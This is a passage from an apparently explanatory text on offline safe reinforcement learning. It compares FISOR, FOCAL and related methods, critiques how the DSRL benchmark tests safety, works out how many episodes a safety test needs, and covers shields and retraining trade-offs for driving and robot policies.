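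The infeasible branch can also compensate for some mistakes in the learned region. In the earlier example, four drivers had 3 free cells at speed 3, and only one braked fully. The learned value was 5.5, so the state was wrongly classified as infeasible. Full braking has $Q_h = -1$, so $A_h = -6.5$, which gives it a very large weight (FISOR caps it at 150). The other three actions have $A_h = 19.5$ and almost no weight. The policy therefore copies the driver who braked fully, so the mistake reduces the reward somewhat but the car stays safe.

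### Three separate learning problems

In a Lagrangian method, the values depend on the current policy, so errors in either one spread to the other. FISOR instead uses values that assume near-optimal behaviour from the next step onwards, which don't depend on the policy being trained. Training therefore divides into three problems:

1. Learn $V_h$ and $Q_h$ from the logged steps with the reversed expectile loss.
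2. Learn the reward values with IQL.
3. Compute $w$ for each logged action and fit the policy.

Errors in the values still affect the policy, but errors in the policy can't affect the values.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with joint training by adapting RCRL, an online method that also uses reachability but trains everything together with a Lagrange multiplier. They added an imitation term so that it could learn from logs. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, the adapted method's average reward was −0.08 and its normalised cost was 17.13, compared with 0.39 and 0.10 for FISOR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the adapted method also used a simpler policy network.

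Learning reward values separately from safety can lower the total reward, a problem the theory doesn't address. Zheng and colleagues argue that choosing the action with the highest reward advantage in each state also maximises total reward. This holds without a safety constraint but can fail with one, because IQL's reward values can include rewards from later unsafe actions. Suppose a road forks. The left branch leads to a gap too narrow to pass safely, and drivers who scraped through earned 10. A car that turns back at the gap earns 2, while the right branch is safe and earns 6. Going left is still feasible because the car can turn back, so FISOR chooses the left branch, which has a value of 10. At the gap, the weight on driving through is zero, so the car turns back and earns 2 instead of 6.

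Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, criticise methods that learn safety and reward values separately and join them with a switching rule, because such methods often sacrifice performance. Their alternative adds a reward target $z$ to the state and learns

$$\hat V(s,z) = \max_\pi \min\Bigl\{\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - z,\; \min_t\bigl(-\gamma^t h(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

This is zero or more only if a single policy can earn at least $z$ without any violation. At the fork, $z = 6$ passes and $z = 10$ fails, so the car goes right. For each state, EpiFlow finds the highest target that passes by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets.

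The combined value is harder to learn from logs, because the network can reduce its training error while fitting only safety and making no use of $z$. EpiFlow therefore also learns separate reward and safety values and penalises $\hat V$ when it exceeds the limits they imply. Tayal and colleagues report competitive rewards and almost no violations on boat navigation and benchmark tasks. Their derivation assumes that each action has only one outcome.

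### Fitting the policy by removing noise

Suppose a parked truck blocks the lane, and half the drivers passed it on the left and half on the right. A Gaussian policy outputs one average action with some random spread around it, so it would steer between the two groups and into the truck. A diffusion policy can learn both ways round. It works as follows:

1. Take a logged action $a$ and mix it with random noise $z$ to get $a_t = \rho_t a + \sigma_t z$. The noise level $t$ sets the two proportions.
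2. Train a network $z_\theta$ to predict the noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level.
3. To drive, start from pure noise and remove the predicted noise in stages. FISOR uses five.

For example, suppose a driver steered by 0.6 and the noise is −0.5. If the action is scaled by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6, the noisy action is $0.48 - 0.30 = 0.18$. The network should predict −0.5 from 0.18. When many logged actions could have produced the same noisy action, the network learns to predict their average noise, and the later stages lead towards one group of actions or the other.

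FISOR's weight multiplies the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w(s,a)\,\|z - z_\theta(a_t, s, t)\|^2\,\right].$$

Giving an action a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times in the logs, and giving it a weight of 0 removes it. The network therefore learns to generate actions from $\pi_\beta \cdot w$, the closed-form policy. Zheng and colleagues prove that an ideal network would learn this policy exactly. Other guided diffusion methods train an extra network to steer the denoising at every noise level, which is difficult and adds errors.

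### Choosing among 16 candidates

A real network can still generate an action that had zero weight, especially one between two safe actions. FISOR therefore draws 16 candidates from the policy in each state and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. If half the policy's actions were unsafe, the chance that all 16 candidates were unsafe would be about 1 in 65,000.

Choosing a safe candidate still depends on the critic, the network that estimates $Q_h$. Taking the lowest of 16 estimates tends to select an action whose danger is underestimated. If all 16 actions are equally dangerous and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the selected action looks about 0.9 safer than it is. Drawing the candidates from a policy trained on logged actions limits this error compared with searching over all possible actions.

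Reward has no role in this last choice. On CarPush1, a navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that more candidates made the policy more conservative but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit.

Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost can make a policy less safe. Wang and Zhang train a plain Gaussian policy to imitate the highest-reward fifth of the logged trajectories that stay within the cost limit. A separate network checks each action the policy proposes, and the method chooses the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates only if the proposed action fails the check. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, choosing the lowest predicted cost at *every* step gave much lower reward and a higher average cost than the full method. The cost network's predictions are based on the policies that generated the data taking over after the next action, so it may rank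 candidates poorly when the proposed action was already safe.

### What each part of FISOR contributes

Zheng and colleagues removed two parts of FISOR, one at a time, on six navigation tasks. One version gave zero weight to logged steps in infeasible states, and the other used a Gaussian policy instead of a diffusion policy. The table gives normalised costs.

| Task | Full FISOR | Without diffusion | Without the infeasible-state goal |
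|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 4.45 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 2.82 | 5.46 |

Each version exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The infeasible-state goal matters so much because the car ends up in infeasible states, and without that goal the policy is not trained on them.

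Diffusion clearly helps when the policy has to fit all the logs, but a policy can be safe without it. Wang and Zhang's method uses a Gaussian policy and met the average cost limit on all 17 of its tasks. However, that limit was twice as high as the one Zheng and colleagues had set for those tasks, and Wang and Zhang had already removed the costly drives. Removing those drives may also leave fewer conflicting ways to act in the same state.

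### FOCAL: following a gradient instead of a weight

FOCAL, a method by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's two goals but replaces the weights and the diffusion model. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network compresses each logged action into a short random code, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from the code and the state. To drive, FOCAL draws a random code and runs the decoder once instead of denoising repeatedly.

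Let $\hat a$ be the reconstructed action. The main part of the training loss is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{feasible:} \quad & \|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r\, Q_r(s, \hat a) \\ \text{infeasible:} \quad & \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h\, Q_h(s, \hat a) \end{aligned}$$

The squared distance keeps the new action near the logged one, and the other term moves it towards more reward or less danger. For each logged step, the method uses the gradient of only one critic, so it doesn't need a weight to balance reward against safety. Training skips the contradictory steps described earlier, as well as steps where the state looks feasible but the logged action doesn't.

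In the feasible case, the loss is lowest near

$$\hat a^* = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\nabla_a Q_r(s, \hat a^*).$$

Suppose a driver braked at 0.5, the estimated reward falls by 0.4 per unit of braking, and $\lambda_r = 0.5$. The target is then 0.4, so the policy learns to brake slightly less than the driver did.

The feasible branch doesn't contain $Q_h$, so a small move towards higher reward can take an action out of the safe region. Keswani and colleagues show that $Q_h$ at the target is at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h / 2$, where $L_r$ and $L_h$ are the steepest slopes of the reward and safety critics. With $\lambda_r = 0.5$, $L_r = 0.4$ and $L_h = 10$, this limit is 1, which is above zero and so doesn't guarantee that the target is safe. The limit also applies only to the training target, so the method has to check the actions again when the car drives.

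FOCAL does this by first setting the spread of the random codes:

$$\sigma_z(s) = \text{the value of } -V_h(s), \text{ kept between } 0.1 \text{ and } 1.$$

The spread is 1 far from danger, where $V_h = -1$, 0.4 at $V_h = -0.4$, and 0.1 near the boundary or beyond it. The policy therefore produces more typical actions as the state gets closer to danger. FOCAL then decodes 16 candidates, discards those with $Q_h > 0$, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If all 16 are discarded, it takes the candidate with the lowest $Q_h$.

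### How exponential weights amplify errors

The first argument for gradients is that the exponential in $w$ amplifies overestimates of the advantage. If an estimate is too high by 0.5, a temperature of 3 multiplies the weight by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, and a temperature of 5 multiplies it by about 12. Underestimates don't cancel this out, because no weight can fall below zero.

Keswani and colleagues model the error in the advantage as Gaussian. Suppose that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average weight is then too high by a factor of $e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2/2}$, and its standard deviation, divided by its average, is $\sqrt{e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2} - 1}$. For FOCAL, they prove a bound on the random variation in the update that grows only in proportion to $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 3$:

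| Standard deviation of the error | Average weight divided by correct weight | Standard deviation of weight divided by its average | FOCAL's bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The theorem applies to uncapped weights, but FISOR caps its weights. In feasible states, the cap is 100, which an action reaches at an advantage of about 1.5. A cap prevents the explosion but gives all actions above it the same weight. FOCAL's bound also contains a factor for how strongly the generated actions respond to the network's parameters, and part of that factor is unbounded. The theorem therefore shows how the errors grow, but not which method has the smaller error in practice.

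Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) provide broader evidence in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, though on tasks without safety constraints. They trained value functions first, then compared ways of extracting policies from them. Following the value function's gradient while staying near the logged actions performed about as well as exponential weighting or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one simulated walking task, the gradient method scored 191 and exponential weighting scored 99.

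Park and colleagues give several reasons. An action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with $e^2$, so a few actions can dominate training and the policy overfits to them. Weighting can also only average logged actions, whereas a gradient can move the policy somewhat beyond them. And since exponential weights are always positive, training pushes up the probability of every logged action, even a bad one. FISOR avoids this last problem for actions it judges unsafe in feasible states by giving them zero weight.

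Going beyond the logged actions can help or harm a safe controller. Unlike IQL, FOCAL evaluates actions missing from the data when it trains the policy, because it needs the critics' slopes at slightly different actions, and a wrong slope can point towards the wall. FISOR evaluates unlogged actions only when it chooses among generated candidates.

### Testing FOCAL's parts

Keswani and colleagues put capped exponential weights into FOCAL and left everything else unchanged. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the cost then varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the gradient version stayed below it. This is a fair test of the two losses, but it covers only two tasks. FISOR uses the same caps and had a final normalised cost of 0 on both tasks, so exponential weights don't by themselves make a policy unsafe.

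They also compared the changing spread with fixed ones. Each entry gives reward and normalised cost.

| Task | Changing with danger | Fixed at 0.1 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.00 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.62 / 1.63 |
| CarRun | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
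| DroneRun | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 1.33 | 0.56 / 1.26 | 0.56 / 0.80 |

Using a narrow spread everywhere wasn't safer. On DroneRun it had the highest cost of the four, perhaps because 16 nearly identical candidates leave little to choose from. The code also clips every random number to ±0.5, which changes about 62% of them at a spread of 1 and almost none at 0.1, so the settings differ less in practice than their nominal spreads do.

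On five other tasks, the policy met the cost limit even with a single candidate, so its safety there came mostly from training. On Hopper, going from 1 candidate to 16 still raised reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered cost from 0.40 to 0. On AntVelocity, leaving out the contradictory steps made little difference, but they made up less than 5% of each training batch, so the test doesn't show whether removing them would hurt on a task with few recoveries.

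FOCAL's clearest advantage is speed. On a simulated walking robot, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, including simulation time. On the same hardware, only FOCAL could act 100 times a second, which allows 10 milliseconds per step.

### What survives approximation

With learned values, the car may leave the feasible region. In feasible states, FISOR still excludes every logged action that its critic classifies as unsafe, however high the action's predicted reward. Safety then depends on whether the critic is accurate and whether the policy and the final action selection avoid the excluded actions.

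On a simple problem, the critic can err on the side of caution. Wang and Zhang trained FISOR's feasibility value for a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle, then compared the resulting safe region with a numerical solution. FISOR wrongly rejected 5.52% of the safe states and accepted 0.00% of the unsafe ones. The dataset included many starts near the obstacle, which real logs may lack.

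Results on the benchmark robots were worse. Keswani and colleagues recorded FOCAL's actions and looked at those followed by a violation later in the episode. The critic had classified 12.5% of these actions as feasible on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Some of them may have been safe, with a later mistake causing the violation. Keswani and colleagues still conclude that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states, even though its average cost stayed within the limit on every task they tested.

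A weaker guarantee is possible with extra data. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts a threshold on held-out examples to control how often it is wrong. The guarantee is probabilistic and requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same source. A new policy can break this condition by driving to places where the logged drivers rarely went.

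## Testing whether the policy is safe

Researchers run the finished policy and count its violations, nearly always in a simulator, because neither a clean dataset nor a learned critic can show that the policy is safe.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the methods described so far were tested on DSRL, which has datasets for 38 tasks in three simulators. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains the task names. For example, CarPush2 is the harder version of a task in which a car pushes a box.

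| Simulator | Tasks | What the robot or vehicle does | What has a cost | Usual cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in a circle (16 tasks), or runs forward (5 tasks) | Entering hazards, or exceeding a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Runs down a corridor or circles | Leaving the safe zone, or exceeding a speed limit | 10, 20, 40 |
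| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, medium or dense traffic | Collisions, or leaving the road | 10, 20, 40 |

The standard procedure, as *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, tests each method at all three limits and with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, so three seeds give three separately trained policies. Each policy usually runs for 20 episodes. The scores are

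$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C}{l},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the average total reward and cost per episode, without discounting, and $l$ is the cost limit. $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards of any trajectory in the dataset. Safety comes first in the comparison, so a method's reward counts only if its normalised cost is at most 1.

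### A soft test for a hard constraint

FISOR's training objective allows no violations, but a policy passes DSRL's safety test if its average cost per episode stays within a limit. Zheng and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.89 for FISOR on CarPush2 with a limit of 10, or about 9 units of cost per episode, so the policy counts as safe. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the car violates the constraint on about 9 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

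The score also doesn't distinguish the scraping policy in the earlier example from the reckless one. A total cost of about 534 over 60 episodes could come from about nine unsafe steps in every episode, or from about 534 unsafe steps in one episode and none in the other 59.

FISOR is designed for zero violations, but its normalised cost was above 0.00 on 19 of its 26 tasks. The other seven may also have had violations, because 0.00 is a rounded figure. With a cost limit of 10, a policy could take two unsafe steps in 60 episodes and still score 0.00.

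A better measure for a hard constraint would be the share of episodes with any violation, but the main results tables for FISOR, FOCAL, CAPS and SDGD don't include it.

### Why papers disagree

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared eight methods on all 38 tasks with a single cost limit of 10. The comparison included the paper's own method, SDGD, a planner that takes the cost limit as an input, and CAPS, which switches between trained policies to suit the limit (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024, *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

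| Method | Safe tasks in its own paper | Limits in its own paper | Safe tasks in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 27 of 38 |
| CAPS | 34 of 38 | Average over the three usual limits | 21 of 38 |
| SDGD | 36 of 38 | 10 | 36 of 38 |
| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | Not included |

Most of FISOR's 11 failures come from the choice of tasks, since nine are on tasks that Zheng and colleagues had not tested. The four worst are on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks, with normalised costs from 8.32 to 15.95. The highest, on PointCircle1, equals about 160 units of cost in a 500-step episode.

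On the 26 tasks that both papers cover, Chen and colleagues found FISOR safe on 24. But for 17 of these tasks their limit was twice as high as the original one. Converting the scores back into cost per episode makes the two tests comparable:

| Task | Original limit | FISOR's cost, Zheng and colleagues | FISOR's cost, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 10 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| CarPush1 | 10 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
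| CarPush2 | 10 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| MetaDrive, easy road, dense traffic | 5 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| MetaDrive, medium road, medium traffic | 5 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| DroneRun | 5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

At the original limits, the two MetaDrive tasks would have failed as well, leaving FISOR safe on 22 of the 26.

The remaining differences can't come from the tasks or the limits, so they must come from seeds, software versions or tuning. Random variation between seeds could explain the difference on CarGoal1, where Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost for FISOR of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.57 across three training runs. It could also explain the difference on Walker2d, where they report 0.97 and Chen and colleagues report 1.10, which makes FISOR safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. The gap on CarPush1 is larger, and neither group explains it.

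The average scores for FISOR in Keswani and colleagues' table match Zheng and colleagues' original results to the second decimal on all 24 tasks the papers share. They are probably from the same runs, so the table isn't a second confirmation of those results.

A simpler explanation for CAPS's drop from 34 safe tasks to 21 is that averaging over limits is lenient. A policy with a cost of 30 in every episode has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. At a limit of 10, its normalised cost would be 3.

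Chemingui and colleagues also counted safe tasks at each level of strictness separately:

| Limit for Safety-Gymnasium | Limit elsewhere | CAPS, safe tasks of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 |

A limit of 10 on every task falls between the limits in the first two rows, and the later result of 21 falls between their results. At a limit of 10, CAPS was safe on four of the 16 navigation tasks in its own paper and on six in Chen and colleagues' test. The two papers' results for CAPS are therefore roughly consistent, even though their headline numbers differ widely. Chemingui and colleagues had noted that DSRL's designers intended higher limits than 5 and 10.

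SDGD's 36 safe tasks are the best result in this comparison, but its own developers ran the comparison and probably knew how to tune SDGD better than the other methods. On MetaDrive, they tried 16 combinations of two settings. The normalised cost ranged from 0.11 to 1.84, and only one combination went over the limit. SDGD failed on PointCircle1 and DroneCircle, with normalised costs of 2.74 and 4.56. On 13 of its 36 safe tasks, the normalised cost was above 0.8, which is reasonable for a method designed to use its budget but isn't close to zero violation.

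FOCAL's results, from November 2026, have the same strengths and weaknesses as FISOR's. Keswani and colleagues found it safe on all 26 tasks they tested, using the same settings throughout. However, their tasks leave out CarPush1 and CarPush2, add Hopper and Walker2d, and include none of the four Circle tasks on which FISOR did worst. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on average in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 against 0.39). On MetaDrive its reward was about the same, but its normalised cost was higher (0.70 against 0.25).

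They also trained FOCAL on three tasks using only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The policies had no violations, but reward on Hopper fell from 0.83 to 0.27.

A designer will deploy a single policy, which could be unsafe even if the average cost over several training runs is within the limit. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so the three values must be roughly 1.9, 0 and 0. One policy had nearly twice the permitted cost, yet the task counts as safe because the average is below the limit of 1. By the same arithmetic, at least one run must have exceeded the limit on CarButton2 and on each of three MetaDrive tasks.

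### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose that a policy breaks the constraint at least once in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The chance of seeing $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 clean episodes, $p$ is 4.9%. A policy that hits the wall in one episode out of 21 could therefore complete all 60 test episodes without hitting it.

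DSRL's 60 episodes come from three policies, so the 4.9% bound applies only to the average of their failure rates. Each policy has only 20 episodes, and 20 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

The reckless policy, which hits the wall in one drive out of 50, has a 67% chance of completing 20 test drives without hitting it, and a 30% chance of completing 60.

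Ruling out rarer failures takes many more episodes:

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed if none fails | Episodes needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

Even the 29,956 episodes in the last row are practical to run in a simulator. At the speeds Keswani and colleagues measured, with 1,000 steps per episode, they would take FOCAL about 12 hours and FISOR about six days on one machine. With a real car, the same number of ten-minute drives would take about 5,000 hours, and any change to the policy would mean starting again.

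The calculation is also valid only if the test episodes are independent and take place in conditions similar to those in which the policy will be used. Tests without failures on dry roads don't bound the failure rate on ice, and tests in a simulator provide little evidence about hazards that the simulator leaves out.

### Estimating safety from the logs alone

Designers of a dangerous system want to avoid running the policy to test it. Off-policy evaluation instead tries to estimate the policy's performance from logs that other policies produced.

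One approach, importance sampling, counts a logged drive more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to produce it. The weight of a drive is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

These weights become extreme over long drives. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the logged drivers to take each action in a 100-step drive, the drive gets a weight of about 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few drives then determine most of the estimate. The designers also have to estimate $\pi_\beta$ for this calculation.

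Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of ratios by training a cost network for the new policy, with the target

$$c(s) + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The new policy chooses the next action $a'$, which may be missing from the logs, so extrapolation error is a problem here too. Evaluation doesn't maximize over actions, so it doesn't favor those with the worst errors, but small errors still add up. If the network underestimates cost by 0.01 per step, its total over 1,000 undiscounted steps is 10 units too low, which equals the whole budget in the strict tests above.

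Chemingui and colleagues tried fitted Q-evaluation inside CAPS. When it supplied the cost estimates, these were often over the limit, so CAPS kept falling back on the action with the lowest estimated cost. CAPS stayed safe but earned much less reward. When fitted Q-evaluation supplied only the reward estimates, CAPS did about as well as before. This fits Guo and colleagues' point that cost estimates, unlike reward estimates, have to be right in absolute terms. Chemingui and colleagues conclude that current off-policy evaluation methods aren't reliable enough to ensure safety.

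In that experiment, the errors happened to be on the cautious side. A designer who has only the logs can't tell whether the errors are cautious or unsafe.

Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in planners that use a separate network to predict the total cost of a partly denoised plan. On several DSRL tasks, the correlation between predicted and true cost was low and unstable.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a new policy causes a type of crash that never appears in the logs, reweighting the logged drives can't reveal it. A neural network might predict the crash from similar situations, but nobody can check that prediction without running the policy.

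### What a shield can guarantee

For small problems, one can prove some safety properties from logs. A shield is a filter that removes risky actions before the policy can choose them. Shields normally require a full model of the system, but Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from a dataset in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Their method still needs a good deal of information beforehand. The designers must supply a finite list of states and actions, and say which states are unsafe and which are targets. They must also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely each one is. The method then works as follows:

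1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Put an interval around each estimate. With $N$ records of an action in a state, the interval extends on each side by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error $\delta$ divided by the number of possible transitions.

3. For each action, find the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Use the worst transition probabilities inside the intervals, and assume the safest choices at all later steps.
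4. Allow the action only if this probability is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the acceptable risk.
5. Improve the logged policy using only the allowed actions. Where an action has too few records, keep the logged policy's probability for it.

For example, take a model with 768 possible transitions and $\delta = 0.1$. An action has 100 records in some state, and none of them led directly to an unsafe state. The interval is 0.22 wide on each side, so the action could still have a 22% chance of ending in disaster, and a shield with $\theta = 0.2$ blocks it. With 121 clean records, the action could pass. For $\theta = 0.01$, it would need about 48,200 records of that one action in that one state. (This leaves out a small correction to the estimates and any risk at later steps.)

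Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action the shield allows has a true chance of at least $1-\theta$ of reaching a target safely, provided the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. The proof assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the shield's threshold, but it doesn't require a neural network to be accurate. In practice some states have no such action, and the method then allows the actions closest to the threshold, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. This probably happened often in their largest test, which used $\theta = 0.01$.

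The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the shield checks each action as if the episode were just starting, without counting the risk from earlier steps. Suppose that at each step the policy takes an action with a 10% chance of immediate disaster, after which a perfectly safe route is still available. Each action passes at $\theta = 0.2$, but after ten steps the chance of a disaster is about 65%. Galesloot and colleagues chose this design because it makes the computation manageable.

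The tests of the shield covered four problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. Three had 26, 50 and 64 states, and the fourth, a simplified Pacman game in a 7-by-7 maze, had about 118,000. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs. These results measure safety only indirectly, because unsafe states count as negative rewards and a policy can have a positive average reward while still sometimes failing.

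More data can make the shield less strict, because more actions pass the threshold as the intervals narrow. On some problems, the shielded version of the logged policy got worse as the dataset grew.

The Pacman game has about as many states as a very coarse model of a car. If position along the road, distance from the wall and speed are each divided into 50 values, the car model has 125,000 states. DSRL's robots have many more variables, so a grid for them would be far larger. It would also treat slightly different situations as the same, because the robots' states are continuous. For such systems, a shield of this kind is currently practical only if the designers can describe the danger with a few variables.

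### A checklist for claims about hard constraints

These checks go roughly from the quickest to the most demanding:

1. Look at what the test measured. If it compared average cost with a limit above zero, it tested a soft constraint, even if the training objective was hard.
2. Multiply the normalised cost by the limit to get the cost per episode. Anything above zero means that the policy broke the hard constraint during the test.
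3. Find out whether the score is for a single limit or an average over several, and compare methods only at the same limit.
4. Compare the list of tasks with the full benchmark, and look for results on the missing ones in other papers.
5. Ask for the results of each training run, including the worst episode and the share of episodes with any violation. Judge the policy that will actually be deployed by its own episodes.
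6. Divide 3 by the number of clean episodes for that policy. If the result is higher than the acceptable failure rate, the test was too short.
7. Check who ran the test and how they chose the settings. If they picked the settings by running policies on the test tasks, a designer with only logs can't repeat the procedure.
8. Treat any safety figure computed from logs alone as an estimate, and don't let it replace a test.
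9. If there is a proof, write down what it assumes about the critic, the data and the randomness of the system. Then check whether it covers the whole episode or only the next action, and whether it applies to the trained policy or to an ideal one.
10. Compare the test conditions with the place where the policy will work, and repeat the test after every change to the policy or its surroundings.

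## What training fixes, and why the weights cannot be changed afterwards

Suppose the car's policy has passed every check, and a year later the operator wants to change its behavior slightly because the city has changed the clearance that cars must keep from parked vehicles, or because passengers have complained about hard braking. Most offline safe methods leave the operator no setting to adjust. Chemingui and colleagues observe that most of them assume the cost limit is known during training, although real limits vary. One of their examples is a crop-spraying drone whose reward is the area it covers and whose cost is the power it uses. The right limit depends on the battery power available, so it can change from flight to flight.

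### What designers set, and where it ends up

The table lists the main choices. Zheng and colleagues used these numbers for FISOR, except those in the second and third rows, which apply to Lagrangian methods.

| Quantity | Setting | Where it ends up | Retraining needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation function $h$ | −1 if safe, 25 if not | Feasibility values, then the policy | Feasibility values and policy |
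| Cost limit | Often 10 to 80 per episode | The multiplier, then the policy | Values and policy |
| Lagrange multiplier | Found during training | The penalised reward, then the policy | Values and policy |
| Weights inside the reward | Chosen along with the reward | Reward values, then the policy | Reward values and policy |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | All values | Everything |
| Expectile | 0.9 | All values | Everything |
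| Temperatures | 3 and 5 | The policy | Policy only |
| Number of candidates | 16 | Used only while driving | None |

A Lagrangian method may finish training with a multiplier of 3, but the policy doesn't take that number as an input, so changing it afterwards has no effect on the car.

The reward reaches the algorithm as a single number, so the weights inside it are easy to overlook. A driving reward might add up progress, comfort and energy use, each with its own weight. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* describes an intensive-care reward with seven parts, whose weights add up to 1. The learning algorithm needs all seven weights before it can start. If the logs keep only the total reward, designers can't change the weights even by retraining, unless they can recompute the parts from the recorded states and actions.

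*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to narrow down the weights by having people compare examples of behaviour and ruling out the weights that contradict their answers. This leaves a region of weights that fit the answers equally well, and somebody still has to pick one point in it before ordinary training can begin.

LexiSafe, which puts safety ahead of reward, has similar settings. Its reward stage has a temperature for reward and a coefficient that holds cost down. Yang and colleagues say that tuning this coefficient by hand can be time-consuming and depends on the case.

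Designers also have to guess how closely the policy should follow the data. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, point out that every offline method fixes a balance between higher estimated return and closeness to the data, and that nobody can determine the right balance with certainty. In FISOR, the temperatures set this balance.

Retraining may be quick. Zheng and colleagues report that a million training steps take about 45 minutes on one graphics card. But the operator may not have the logs, and the new policy needs new safety tests.

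### The policy stores only a product

FISOR's policy network learns the logged behaviour multiplied by a weight, $\pi_\beta \cdot w$. It does not store the two factors separately, which is the first reason the trade-off is hard to change.

Suppose the car comes up behind a parked truck. The required clearance is 0.5 metres, and some logged drivers passed at 0.4 metres, which counts as unsafe.

| Logged action | Logged share | Reward advantage | Safe | Policy at temperature 1 | Policy at temperature 3 |
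|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Pass wide | 0.3 | 1 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Pass close | 0.1 | 2 | No | 0 | 0 |

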